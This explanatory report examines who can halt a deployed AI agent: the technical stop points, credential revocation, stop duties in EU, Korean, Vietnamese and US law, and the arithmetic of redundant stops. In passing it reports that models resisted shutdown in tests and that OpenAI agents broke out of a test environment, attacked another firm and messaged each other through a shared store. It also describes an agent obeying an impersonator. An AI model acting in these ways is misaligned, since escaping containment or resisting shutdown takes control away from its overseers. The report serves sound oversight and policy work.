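# Redundant and overlapping authority to stop a deployed AI agent

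## The parts of a running AI agent and who can stop each

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, such as a web browser, a database or a payment account, with little human supervision. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and buy goods. One firm seldom owns every part of an agent. A developer trains the underlying model and usually serves it over the internet. A deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to work and for whom it acts. A cloud host rents out the servers, and platforms (shops, code repositories, payment networks) own the services on which the agent acts. Any of these parties, called stop holders, can halt the agent or some part of it.

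Authority to stop a deployed agent is therefore usually spread over several firms, and it may overlap. Overlap lets a second party act when the first fails to. But the parties may disagree, or each may leave the decision to another, and every additional party is one more that could halt a harmless agent by mistake. Whether the benefit outweighs these risks depends on what each party can stop and what keeps running afterward.

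### The model and the program

An imaginary furniture maker uses an agent to keep hinges in stock. The agent program is ordinary software that the company wrote and runs on a rented server. If the company had bought the program, whoever sold it would be another party, the agent builder. Each morning the program sends the stock list to a model that a developer serves over the internet. The model outputs a text request to search an online marketplace for hinges. The program runs the search and sends the results to the model, which then outputs a request to order 2,000 hinges from a particular seller. The program signs in to the marketplace with the company's credential (the password or digital key for its account) and submits the order.

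The model only requests an action, such as a purchase, and a separate program carries it out. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machines and now AI, gives the example of a model asked to send an email. The model produces a request, and the rest depends on the program that holds the account. Because that program is conventional software, someone can halt it by revoking the credential, closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model produces. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so the stop must lie outside the agent, in controls that the agent cannot alter. TechTarget, a trade publication, likewise advises companies to keep the kill switch in a control system separate from the model's reasoning.

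### Six places to make a halt

Perez lists six places where someone can halt a running agent: the model's output, the interfaces to tools, the server that runs the agent program, the servers that run the model, the processors in those servers, and the power supply. Halting the agent at only one of these places does not stop it completely.

The developer normally controls the model's output. If the developer refuses the furniture maker's requests, the program receives no new instructions, but it may still carry out the ones it has, such as submitting an order for hinges that the model has already requested. The program may also be able to switch to another model. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models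 from everyone. According to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026), running sessions began to fail while new requests quietly fell back to an alternative. Chizhik's *Frontier model offline by official order* (2026) concludes that cloud customers' own architecture determines whether such a withdrawal causes an outage or a seamless switch. Designing for the switch makes sense for a business that wants continuity, but it also means that a developer's stop may end only the use of one model while the agent carries on with the next.

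The deployer usually controls the agent's interfaces to tools. The furniture maker can cut the program's connection to the marketplace and leave everything else in place. Perez warns that a program that loses one tool may retry, substitute another or send the task through a different channel. If this program also has a login for a second marketplace, or can email suppliers directly, it may still order the hinges.

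The deployer or the cloud host can end the loop by shutting down the program's server, which leaves the model available to every other customer. But someone can start the program again elsewhere, and much hosting software does this automatically because it is designed to keep programs running through faults.

A developer can refuse one customer's requests and keep serving the others, but shutting down the servers that run the model affects everyone who calls it. Neither step stops the agent program itself or the calls it has already made to other services.

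Perez names the chip maker or a regulator as the typical holder of control over the processors, but existing controls cover only who may acquire the chips. Export rules provide no way to switch off a chip already in use. Engineers have proposed processors that need periodic permission to keep working, but no law in force covers that kind of control.

Cutting the power is one of the weaker ways to stop an agent. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks disconnection from the grid last of six responses, as the least precise and the costliest. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Perez adds that even a successful cut may corrupt the logs investigators would need, and that it does nothing about effects outside the building.

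Perez acknowledges that the list is not exhaustive. Colgan and colleagues include the network between a data centre and the rest of the world. A halt there would need many private carriers to act together, and it could fail if they missed one path. Perez adds another point of control that came to light in July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke out of their test environment and attacked another company's systems. Those agents had exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that store to them would have been another way to intervene, but nobody had thought of it as a stop.

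### Capacity and authority

Perez lists a typical controller for each site, but whether a particular firm can act there depends on how the customer bought the service. The companies' documentation shows how much this varies.

Customers can reach Anthropic's Claude models directly through Anthropic or through two Amazon Web Services (AWS) offerings, Amazon Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS. AWS's *Build AI agents that scale* says the most fundamental difference between the three is who operates the inference stack, the machinery that runs the model and returns its answers. Anthropic operates it when customers go direct, and AWS operates it on Bedrock, which resells many firms' models. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs the model while AWS handles sign-in, access control and billing. Anthropic and AWS describe this arrangement in the same words in their separate documentation.

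So the developer of a model may be unable to switch it off. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that each model on Bedrock runs in a deployment account inside AWS, which the model's developer cannot access. Anthropic therefore had to go through AWS on 12 June. Reuters' *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* carried AWS's notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for all users in all regions. A fuller copy of the notice, in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), gives compliance with the government's directive as the reason. It also told customers that they could continue using all the other models, so an agent with a fallback could keep running on the same service.

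People tend to conflate the capacity to stop something with the authority to stop it. Capacity is the technical means, and authority is the right to use that means, whether the right comes from law, contract or position. In this case, Anthropic had the authority to withdraw its model from Bedrock, but AWS had the capacity. The stop worked because AWS did as Anthropic asked. This was about the easiest case possible, because both were large firms with a shared interest in obeying the government.

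Someone may also be able to stop an agent without having the authority to do so. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger, who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

A developer may have neither. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a developer licenses its model to a mid-sized firm, which alters it and runs it on leased machines. The licence governs what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no operational control over the result. Developers have similarly little control over copies that anyone can download, and those copies can also bypass the customer's controls. AWS explains how an organisation can use a policy to block its staff from using the DeepSeek-R1 model, but notes that this method does not apply to copies that staff import themselves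 or run directly on rented servers.

The number of firms that can cut off the furniture maker's model depends on how it buys access, which it probably decided for other reasons. Only the developer can do so if the furniture maker buys directly, and only the cloud host can on Bedrock. On Claude Platform on AWS, two firms appear able to, since Anthropic can stop the model from answering and AWS can refuse the sign-in.

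A party that can stop an agent may still have a poor view of what it is doing. For the publicly released Fable models, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all traffic for up to 30 days so that automated systems can screen it offline. This screening may reveal a pattern of misuse, but it is unlikely to show AWS that the furniture maker already has enough hinges.

### Hard and soft stops

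The deployer can control an agent most directly through its identity, the record it uses to sign in to other services. Perez distinguishes a hard stop, which revokes an agent's identity and all its authorisations, from a soft stop, which narrows its permissions or its access to tools. TechTarget draws the distinction differently. Its hard stop also terminates the running program and its network connections, and its soft version is a pause that suspends one session or queue of transactions without crashing the rest.

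Okta, a company that sells sign-in and access management, promises in a product announcement a "kill switch" that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens, the temporary passes that a program obtains when it signs in and then shows to other services. The procedure in Okta's support article is slower. An administrator must manually disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. The agent can then obtain no new tokens, but the ones it already holds remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them as well. No automatic trigger exists yet. Okta tells customers who want a near-real-time response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for responding manually.

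The announcement and the support article are compatible, because an administrator can revoke tokens explicitly. But someone who only deactivates an agent may leave it with tokens that still work. For agents that send their traffic through Okta's gateway, deactivation also blocks unexpired tokens. The same documentation lists separate switches for an agent's connections to particular resources and for individual tool servers, which allow a soft stop. It also notes that deleting an agent removes it from Okta but leaves it in the provider's own application, and that administrators cannot delete imported agents at all.

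Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how an administrator of Entra, its equivalent service, can disable one agent's identity or impose a temporary, reversible block on tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. The administrator can also take the milder step of revoking permissions on a blueprint, the template from which several agents' identities derive. Microsoft recommends trying the organisation-wide block in report-only mode first, because existing agents might fail and some features might fail quietly. It also warns that such blocks could push staff to build agents under generic software identities, which are harder to recognise as agents. Some older agents already use generic identities, so a block aimed only at agent identities would presumably miss them.

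An identity service can cut off only the access that goes through it. If the furniture maker's program signs in to the marketplace with a key that the marketplace issued, that key still works after the company deactivates the agent at Okta or Microsoft, and the company must cancel it at the marketplace. Colgan and colleagues point to a worse case, in which the agent holds credentials that no human knows about.

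### An order in progress

Suppose the agent has misread the stock list and is ordering far too many hinges, and one of the four parties decides to stop it. The effect on the order depends on which party acts and how far the order has got. The table applies Perez's general account of partial halts to this case. For the marketplace, the outcome would depend on its own terms.

| Who stops what | Order requested by the model, not yet submitted | Order accepted, goods not yet shipped | What keeps running |
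|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refuses the company's requests | The program can still submit it | Stands | The program, its credentials and any fallback model |
| Cloud host shuts down the program's server | Never leaves the server | Stands, though the confirmation may be lost | The model, the credentials and any copy of the program elsewhere |
| Furniture maker revokes the marketplace credential | The marketplace rejects it | Stands until a person cancels it with another login | The program, which may try other suppliers |
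| Marketplace suspends the account | The marketplace rejects it | The marketplace can hold it, cancel it or let it ship | The program and its access to every other shop |

Stops are redundant if any one of them alone halts the whole activity. A partial stop halts one part and leaves other parts, or pending actions, running. The furniture maker's four stops are nearly redundant for future orders on this marketplace, provided that the program has no second model to call and no copy on another server. They are not redundant for the order that the marketplace has already accepted. The developer and the cloud host cannot affect that order, and the furniture maker can only ask for a cancellation, which the marketplace may or may not grant. Treating the four stops as interchangeable would therefore overstate the odds of stopping the agent in time.

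A hard stop, which revokes the credential outright, prevents the program from making more purchases but also from cancelling the ones it has made. A soft stop could remove the permission to buy and leave the permission to view and cancel orders. The soft stop is better if the program is merely mistaken about the stock. If an attacker has taken control of the program, the company will want to revoke the credential at once and have a person cancel the orders.

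Shutting down the server at the wrong moment can also do damage. If the host shuts it down after the program has submitted the order but before the confirmation arrives, the marketplace has an order for 2,000 hinges and the company has no record of it. When someone restarts the program the next day, it finds the stock still low and orders 2,000 more. Programmers have standard protections against this, such as a unique number on each order that lets the marketplace detect a repeat, but whoever stops the server from outside cannot know whether the program uses them.

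The company needs to reach a safe state, in which the halted system does no further harm and its pending work is closed or held. For the purchasing agent, that would mean no new orders, a decision on every order already submitted, and company records that match the marketplace's. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt certain high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez objects that the Act never defines the term. He argues that whether an agent has reached a safe state depends on which site someone stopped and what they preserved at each step. He compares the task to shutting down a chemical plant, where operators follow a set order because an abrupt halt can cause a chemical release. An agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each in turn. None of the four parties can do all of that alone. The furniture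 maker comes closest, but it needs the marketplace's order records.

Stopping an agent does not undo some of its effects. Perez lists messages already sent, orders and payments already placed, calendar entries, and altered records, including changes in systems the deployer owns. TechTarget suggests that a company might roll back work interrupted mid-transaction, which can succeed within the company's own database but cannot reverse what other people have done in response. If the seller has packed the hinges and turned away another buyer, a return and a refund are new transactions that burden both sides and need the seller's agreement.

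## What laws, company policies and contracts say about stopping

The furniture maker, its developer, its cloud host and the marketplace can each halt something. Statutes, the firms' own policies and the contracts between them determine whether they may or must do so. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments to find out which ones deal with stopping. He included laws and international agreements whose main purpose is to govern AI systems or services, along with technical standards and large developers' safety policies. He excluded laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and laws that only forbid a particular output.

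Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding stop requirement, which Perez defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the capacity to halt. They are the European Union's AI Act, two Korean framework acts, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two sets of Chinese rules for AI services, and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU act, the older Korean act and the Vietnamese law apply to a running system. The other four provide for suspending a service or ending someone's use of it. No instrument provides for a halt at several places at once, and none in force covers the servers a deployment runs on, the processors or the power supply.

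The ratio of seven in forty depends somewhat on how one counts. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which address much the same problem and impose no duty to stop. Counting them as one entry makes the ratio seven in twenty-eight. Perez also excluded measures that suspend a single user and leave the service running for everyone else. That suits a study of how to stop an AI system, but stopping one company's agent often means suspending a single user. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, allow a provider to suspend a user who uses the service for unlawful purposes. There is therefore a little more law on cutting off one customer than the count suggests, though the Chinese rules mainly concern forbidden content rather than an agent's actions.

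### The European chain of stop holders

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for high-risk systems, meaning AI used for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or built into certain regulated products. An agent that reorders hinges would almost certainly not count as high-risk. Suppose the furniture maker also buys an agent to screen job applicants. An agent builder sells it and runs it on another firm's model. A manager at the furniture maker notices that the agent rejects nearly everyone over fifty. Under the Act, the builder is the agent's provider and the furniture maker is its deployer. Five parties have some power or duty to stop the agent or its model.

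| Stop holder | Occasion | Measure | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human overseer, here the manager (Article 14(4)(e)) | The overseer's own judgment | Interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, which the provider must build | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer (Article 26(5)) | Reason to consider that use according to the instructions may present a risk | Suspend its own use | 2 December 2027 |
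| Provider (Article 20) | Reason to consider that the system breaches the Act | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall it | 2 December 2027 |
| National market surveillance authority (Article 79) | A finding that a system presents a risk and breaches the Act | Require correction, withdrawal or recall within 15 working days at most, then impose measures itself | 2 August 2026 |
| European Commission (Article 93) | Where it judges this necessary, for general-purpose models only | Request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines for refusal | 2 August 2026 |

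The Act sets out duties to notify much more precisely than duties to stop a system. When the furniture maker suspends its use of the system, it must inform the authority and either the builder or a distributor. If it has identified a serious incident, it must tell the builder first. A builder that takes corrective action must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its other customers and importers. The builder has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident to the authority, or ten if someone has died. Perez observes that these rules set the order in which the parties learn of a problem but not the order in which they act. Nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped running. Neither Article 20 nor Article 26(5) requires anyone to tell the model's developer, the cloud host or the platforms on which an agent acts, although each of them can halt part of the agent.

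The Act has one rule about who acts first. Under Article 79, the authority imposes its own measures only after the operator has failed to take adequate action. The Act sets no order among the manager, the furniture maker and the builder. Their stops are redundant for this employer, since any one of them ends the screening there. But the furniture maker's suspension affects one employer, while the builder's withdrawal affects every customer, and the Act does not require the narrower stop to come first.

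The private duties also depend on the judgment of the party that bears them. The furniture maker must suspend its use of the agent when it has "reason to consider" that the agent may present a risk even if staff follow the instructions. The builder writes those instructions, and Perez notes that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding such risks. In the example, the manager can see the pattern of rejections, but a subtler fault might be visible only to the builder, who would lose sales by acting on it.

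Responsibility can also move away from the firm best able to stop the system. If the furniture maker puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The builder is then no longer that system's provider, though it may still be running the software. Under the Act as the European Union amended it in July 2026, the former provider must hand over technical documentation, describe known failure modes and give access for testing. These duties are for complying with the Act, and the amended article does not mention helping with a shutdown.

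### What applies in Europe now

The same amendment postponed the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems and the requirement for a stop button. These now begin on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In December 2026, the manager therefore has no statutory right to a stop button, and the furniture maker has no duty under the Act to suspend the agent.

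The amendment did not delay the public authorities' powers. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, in which 2 August 2026 remains the general date of application and covers Articles 79 and 93. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, a law firm's note, adds that the obligations for general-purpose models were not deferred either. The two public bodies can therefore act today, even though they are farthest from the agent and the Act does not yet bind the parties closest to it. The national authority's powers are narrower for now than the table suggests. The requirements it would normally enforce against a high-risk system do not yet apply, so it can presumably act only on the Act's outright prohibitions, its transparency rules and the other provisions already in effect.

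Some agents may stay exempt for longer, because a high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Agents change often, so many would lose this exemption quickly, though people could dispute which updates count as significant under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

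The amendment also reduced the overlap between public bodies. Where one firm develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, now has exclusive competence over that firm as a provider. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and systems that banks or police forces provide. A national authority that suspects such a firm of an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. The AI Office must notify the national authority before restricting a system in that country's market. This arrangement avoids conflicting orders to the same developer, but no national authority can step in if the AI Office is slow or mistaken. National authorities remain responsible for separate deployers, so if the furniture maker had bought its screening agent from the model's developer,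 two regulators would still share the case.

### Korea and Vietnam

Since 2020, Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The request can go to whoever develops, uses or provides the technology, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Unlike most of the European duties, this duty can apply before the company concludes that something is wrong.

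But the Korean act names no lead agency to make a shutdown request and does not specify whether the developer, the provider or the user should receive it. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole central government, with no dedicated institution behind it, would work in a real emergency. The science minister may also only recommend that firms build the shutdown function, so an agency could send its request to a firm that has none, and the firm could plausibly claim that as good cause for not complying. Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does not fix these problems. It allows the minister to order an operator to end a violation of safety duties, but only after an investigation, and it mentions emergency shutdown only in a provision that funds research on how to implement it.

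Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, assigns the tasks more fully than any other national instrument in the survey. When a serious incident occurs, Article 12 requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall the system promptly and to notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. State agencies may also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail to act. For older systems still within a transitional period, the authority can request a suspension before any incident if it finds that they risk serious harm.

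Vietnam's law differs most from the EU act in what it requires of deployers. The EU act will require a deployer to suspend its own use, whereas Article 12 of Vietnam's law requires it to report and cooperate but not to stop. The furniture maker could meet that duty by telling the builder that the agent was misbehaving, even if the agent carried on. Vietnam's law also gives developers and providers the same duty without ranking them, and it has no procedure for confirming that a combined stop has worked.

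### The American bills

No US federal statute creates a power designed to stop a running AI system, and the government used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives the recipient of a report the power to halt the model.

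H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would impose duties on some companies that operate AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. The bill covers a company if it operates such a system or one that incorporates it, offers the technology to third parties, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A furniture maker that offers its model to nobody would not be covered. A cloud host that resells a developer's model might well be covered alongside the developer, because the definition depends on operating and offering the technology, not on having trained it. Two firms could then have the same duties over one model, and the bill does not provide for coordination between them.

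Each covered company would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing outputs;
- terminate users' access;
- suspend an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk of a covered incident or of a breach of the law or the terms of service;
- shut the technology down.

When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would also have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. A backup, like any fallback model, could keep a misbehaving agent program running, and none of the four capacities expressly covers that program or its credentials.

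The emergency power begins when the Secretary determines, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident "has occurred". Covered incidents include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. They also include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability or action from a monitoring mechanism, and loss of control, even if these cause no damage. The bill defines loss of control as the pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this definition sets no minimum level of harm, so the Secretary would decide how broadly to apply it. The order must be proportionate to the incident.

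A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights (the numbers set in training) and its operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must then verify this by audit or inspection, a step the European chain lacks. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary has five days to decide, and silence counts as refusal. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. This design puts speed ahead of protecting a company that the Secretary has stopped by mistake.

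It is doubtful that the bill would have covered the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, began inside an internal test of an unreleased model. The bill excludes incidents during adversarial testing or "other structured testing", and it covers companies that offer their systems to third parties. The exclusion for adversarial testing arguably would not apply, because the bill defines such testing as taking place in a controlled environment, which agents on the open internet have left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so that exclusion could still apply, and the model was still unreleased.

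California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In specified circumstances, the bill extended the shutdown duty to operators of computing clusters, the large groups of servers on which models train and run. The developer and the cluster operator would then both have had to be able to stop the same model. That is closer to redundancy than anything in H.R. 9917, which could bind a cloud host only as a seller of the model. But the federal bill would let a government official order a halt to a running system, which according to Perez no earlier American proposal had done. Neither bill specifies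 the order in which several stops should happen.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The accompanying framework (Anthropic, 2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The spending test would include a well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which H.R. 9917 would not cover. A power to block releases would not stop an agent that the furniture maker had already put to work, unless it also allowed the government to withdraw the model.

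H.R. 9917 is still in committee. It had one cosponsor when it was introduced on 23 July 2026, according to Perez, and twelve, from both parties, by late October, according to PolicyRisk's online bill tracker, *AI Kill Switch Act*. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair in November, wants Congress to pass it in the few weeks before the new Congress convenes in January. If that fails, a member will have to reintroduce it. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), also pending, concerns oversight of advanced AI. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors outlined a revision on 19 November that would keep more protective state laws, but no revised text had followed.

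### Developers' own policies

The largest developers publish frameworks for managing severe risks that treat stopping mostly as a decision about development or release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company, in some competitive situations, to delay development and deployment as needed. Google DeepMind's framework provides for withholding deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt further development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Perez found no provision in any of the three for stopping a model that is already running.

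Such a halt can be narrow. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated test environments, but continued developing it.

Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard requires that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. The developer must also describe its plan for rolling the system back and how long it takes to switch features off everywhere they run. This time matters for agents because an agent that makes purchases can keep buying until the stop reaches it. The Standard assumes that a system can be interrupted but doesn't require anyone to build that ability, and it qualifies part of the oversight duty with "when possible".

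The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does cover models already on the market. Signatories commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its systemic risks are unacceptable, but each signatory decides for itself what is acceptable. Anthropic showed that a developer can act quickly when it withdrew two models within hours of the government's order in June. But the companies' published policies do not commit them to stopping an agent in service this way, and they deal far more with catastrophic risks than with problems like an agent making runaway purchases for one customer.

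### Contracts between the firms

Contracts fill some of this gap. A supplier's terms of service typically allow it to cut off a customer who breaks them, without a regulator's order. H.R. 9917 requires companies to be able to suspend accounts that violate such terms. These terms are probably the most immediate source of authority over the furniture maker's agent, because the furniture maker has agreed to separate terms with the developer, the cloud host and the marketplace. Each agreement binds only its two parties, so a marketplace that suspends the account for suspicious orders has no reason, under that agreement alone, to warn the developer whose model is producing them.

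Legislators have begun to prescribe some of these terms. California's AI Transparency Act requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. The customer must then stop using the system, and public lawyers can sue to enforce this. China's 2026 rules for human-like AI services, such as companion apps, also require app stores to refuse or remove apps that break the rules.

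Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its model, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article does not cover what they owe each other when someone has to stop the system. Perez found no instrument that requires the firms behind a shared deployment to cooperate in stopping it. They could add such a duty to their contracts, but it would have to bind firms that often have no contract with each other, such as the furniture maker's developer and its marketplace.

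Without such a duty, cooperation depends on goodwill. Perez gives the example of the Conficker worm, malicious software that began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the registries that manage web addresses all had to help contain it. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Even a complete set of duties would not guarantee that anyone acted on them. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that a federal shutdown order under H.R. 9917 would still rely on private companies to cooperate. People also stop AI systems without any law written for the purpose. Hugging Face used its own defences to halt the intrusion by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose agents they were. An executive order had assigned AI security tasks to five senior officials a week before the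 government acted against Fable and Mythos, but according to Perez, none of the five took part in the stop.

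## The arithmetic of several stops

Suppose the developer, the cloud host, the furniture maker and the marketplace all have the capacity and the authority to stop the purchasing agent. Each can still make two kinds of error: a missed stop, when it fails to stop an agent it should have stopped, and a false stop, when it stops an agent it should have left running. Adding parties usually makes one error rarer and the other more common. The size of each effect depends on how many parties must act before the agent halts.

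This example assumes that in each review, each party misses a real danger with probability 0.2 and wrongly stops a harmless agent with probability 0.01. These are illustrative round numbers, not measurements. The example also assumes that the parties err independently, so one party's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

### When any one party can stop the agent

If any one of the four parties can halt the whole agent, a danger gets through only when all four miss it. The probability of that is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, which is one danger in 625, compared with one in five for a single party. In general, if each of n parties misses a danger with probability m, all of them miss it with probability mⁿ.

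Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, made the classic case for this kind of overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an emergency landing he had lived through, in which the airliner's rudder malfunctioned and the pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft. Landau thought government offices could become reliable in the same way, although administrators tended to treat duplication as waste. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he drew on the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that failures fall geometrically as spare units are steadily added, which keeps the cost manageable. In the example here, each additional party cuts missed stops to a fifth of what they were.

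Adding parties also makes false stops more likely. In a single review, all four parties leave a harmless agent alone with probability 0.99⁴, or about 0.961, so at least one of them stops it 3.9% of the time. If they review the agent every month, the chance of at least one false stop in a year is about 38%, compared with 11% for a single party.

A theory of reliability therefore has to count both errors. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann, 1993) extended Landau's work to do this and applied the result to NASA before and after it lost the space shuttle Challenger. A space agency can launch a shuttle that is unsafe, or it can ground one that would have flown safely. Giving more officials the power to halt a launch on their own makes the first error less likely and the second more likely.

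The problem can arise even when everyone is careful and well-intentioned. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered several parties who all want the common good and can each act alone. Each party estimates the value of acting, with some random error, and acts if its estimate is positive. The party with the highest estimate therefore decides for everyone, and when the action is a stop, this is the most alarmed party. The more parties there are, the more likely the highest estimate is to be too high.

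If each party has a probability p of acting wrongly, the probability that at least one of n parties does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With four parties and an error rate of 1%, this gives the 3.9%. But Bostrom and colleagues derive p from how bad the action is. If its true value lies one standard deviation of the estimation error below zero, each party misjudges it about 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four parties acts is about 50%. An error rate of 1% is therefore appropriate only for a plainly harmless agent. A harmless agent that looks suspicious, perhaps because it has placed an unusually large order for good reasons, would face a much higher risk of a false stop.

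One remedy in the paper is for each party to demand stronger evidence when others can also act. In a version of the model where the true values and the errors are equally spread out, each of two parties should act only if its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. A party can apply this only if it knows roughly how many others hold a stop, and the developer may not know which marketplaces the furniture maker's agent uses.

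Another remedy gives the decision to one member of the group, even an arbitrary one such as the tallest. In the example, that would lower false stops back to 1% but raise missed stops back to 20%. The curse is a reason to restrict solo stops only if avoiding false stops matters enough to accept more missed stops.

Bostrom and colleagues grant that the problem is milder when someone can undo the action, and someone can often restart an agent after a false stop. They also concede that mavericks and whistleblowers who defied their peers may have done more good than harm overall, but they suggest that successes may be more memorable and that other pressures may have made people too reluctant to act alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, uses this concession against them. The point about mavericks has some force for AI agents, because the only party that wants to stop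 an agent may also be the only one able to see the danger.

### When two or more must agree

A compromise is to halt the agent only when at least two parties want to. Engineers call this a k-of-n rule, where k is the number that must agree and n is the number of parties. A danger then gets through if no party or only one notices it, which has a probability of 0.2⁴ + 4 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about 2.7%.

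| Rule | Real danger missed | Harmless agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single party decides | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of four | 0.16% | 3.9% |
| Any two of four | 2.7% | 0.06% |
| Any three of four | 18% | 0.0004% |
| All four | 59% | Almost never |

Requiring two of the four to agree is better on both counts than relying on a single party. But the firms would need an agreement to set it up, since each can already act alone on its own servers or accounts. Stopping the agent would also take longer than if any one party could do it, because the agent would keep ordering until the second-fastest party acted.

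*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if either of two reviewers accepts it, with a "hierarchy", in which both must accept it. When the project is stopping an agent, a polyarchy makes more justified stops than a hierarchy, but also more false ones. The two systems give different results only when the reviewers disagree, so the choice depends on whether stops that only one reviewer supports are worth making on average.

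Dangerous cases are probably rare among reviews of an agent. If they make up 1% of 10,000 reviews, there are 100 dangerous cases and 9,900 harmless ones. Two reviewers would disagree on 32 of the dangerous cases and about 196 of the harmless ones. Letting either reviewer stop the agent, rather than requiring both, therefore causes about six additional false stops for each additional danger caught. With four parties, letting any one stop the agent, rather than requiring two, catches about 2.6 more dangers and causes about 384 more false stops, or 150 for each additional danger. A company worried about surplus hinges would not accept that ratio, though it might be reasonable for an agent that could break into other firms' systems.

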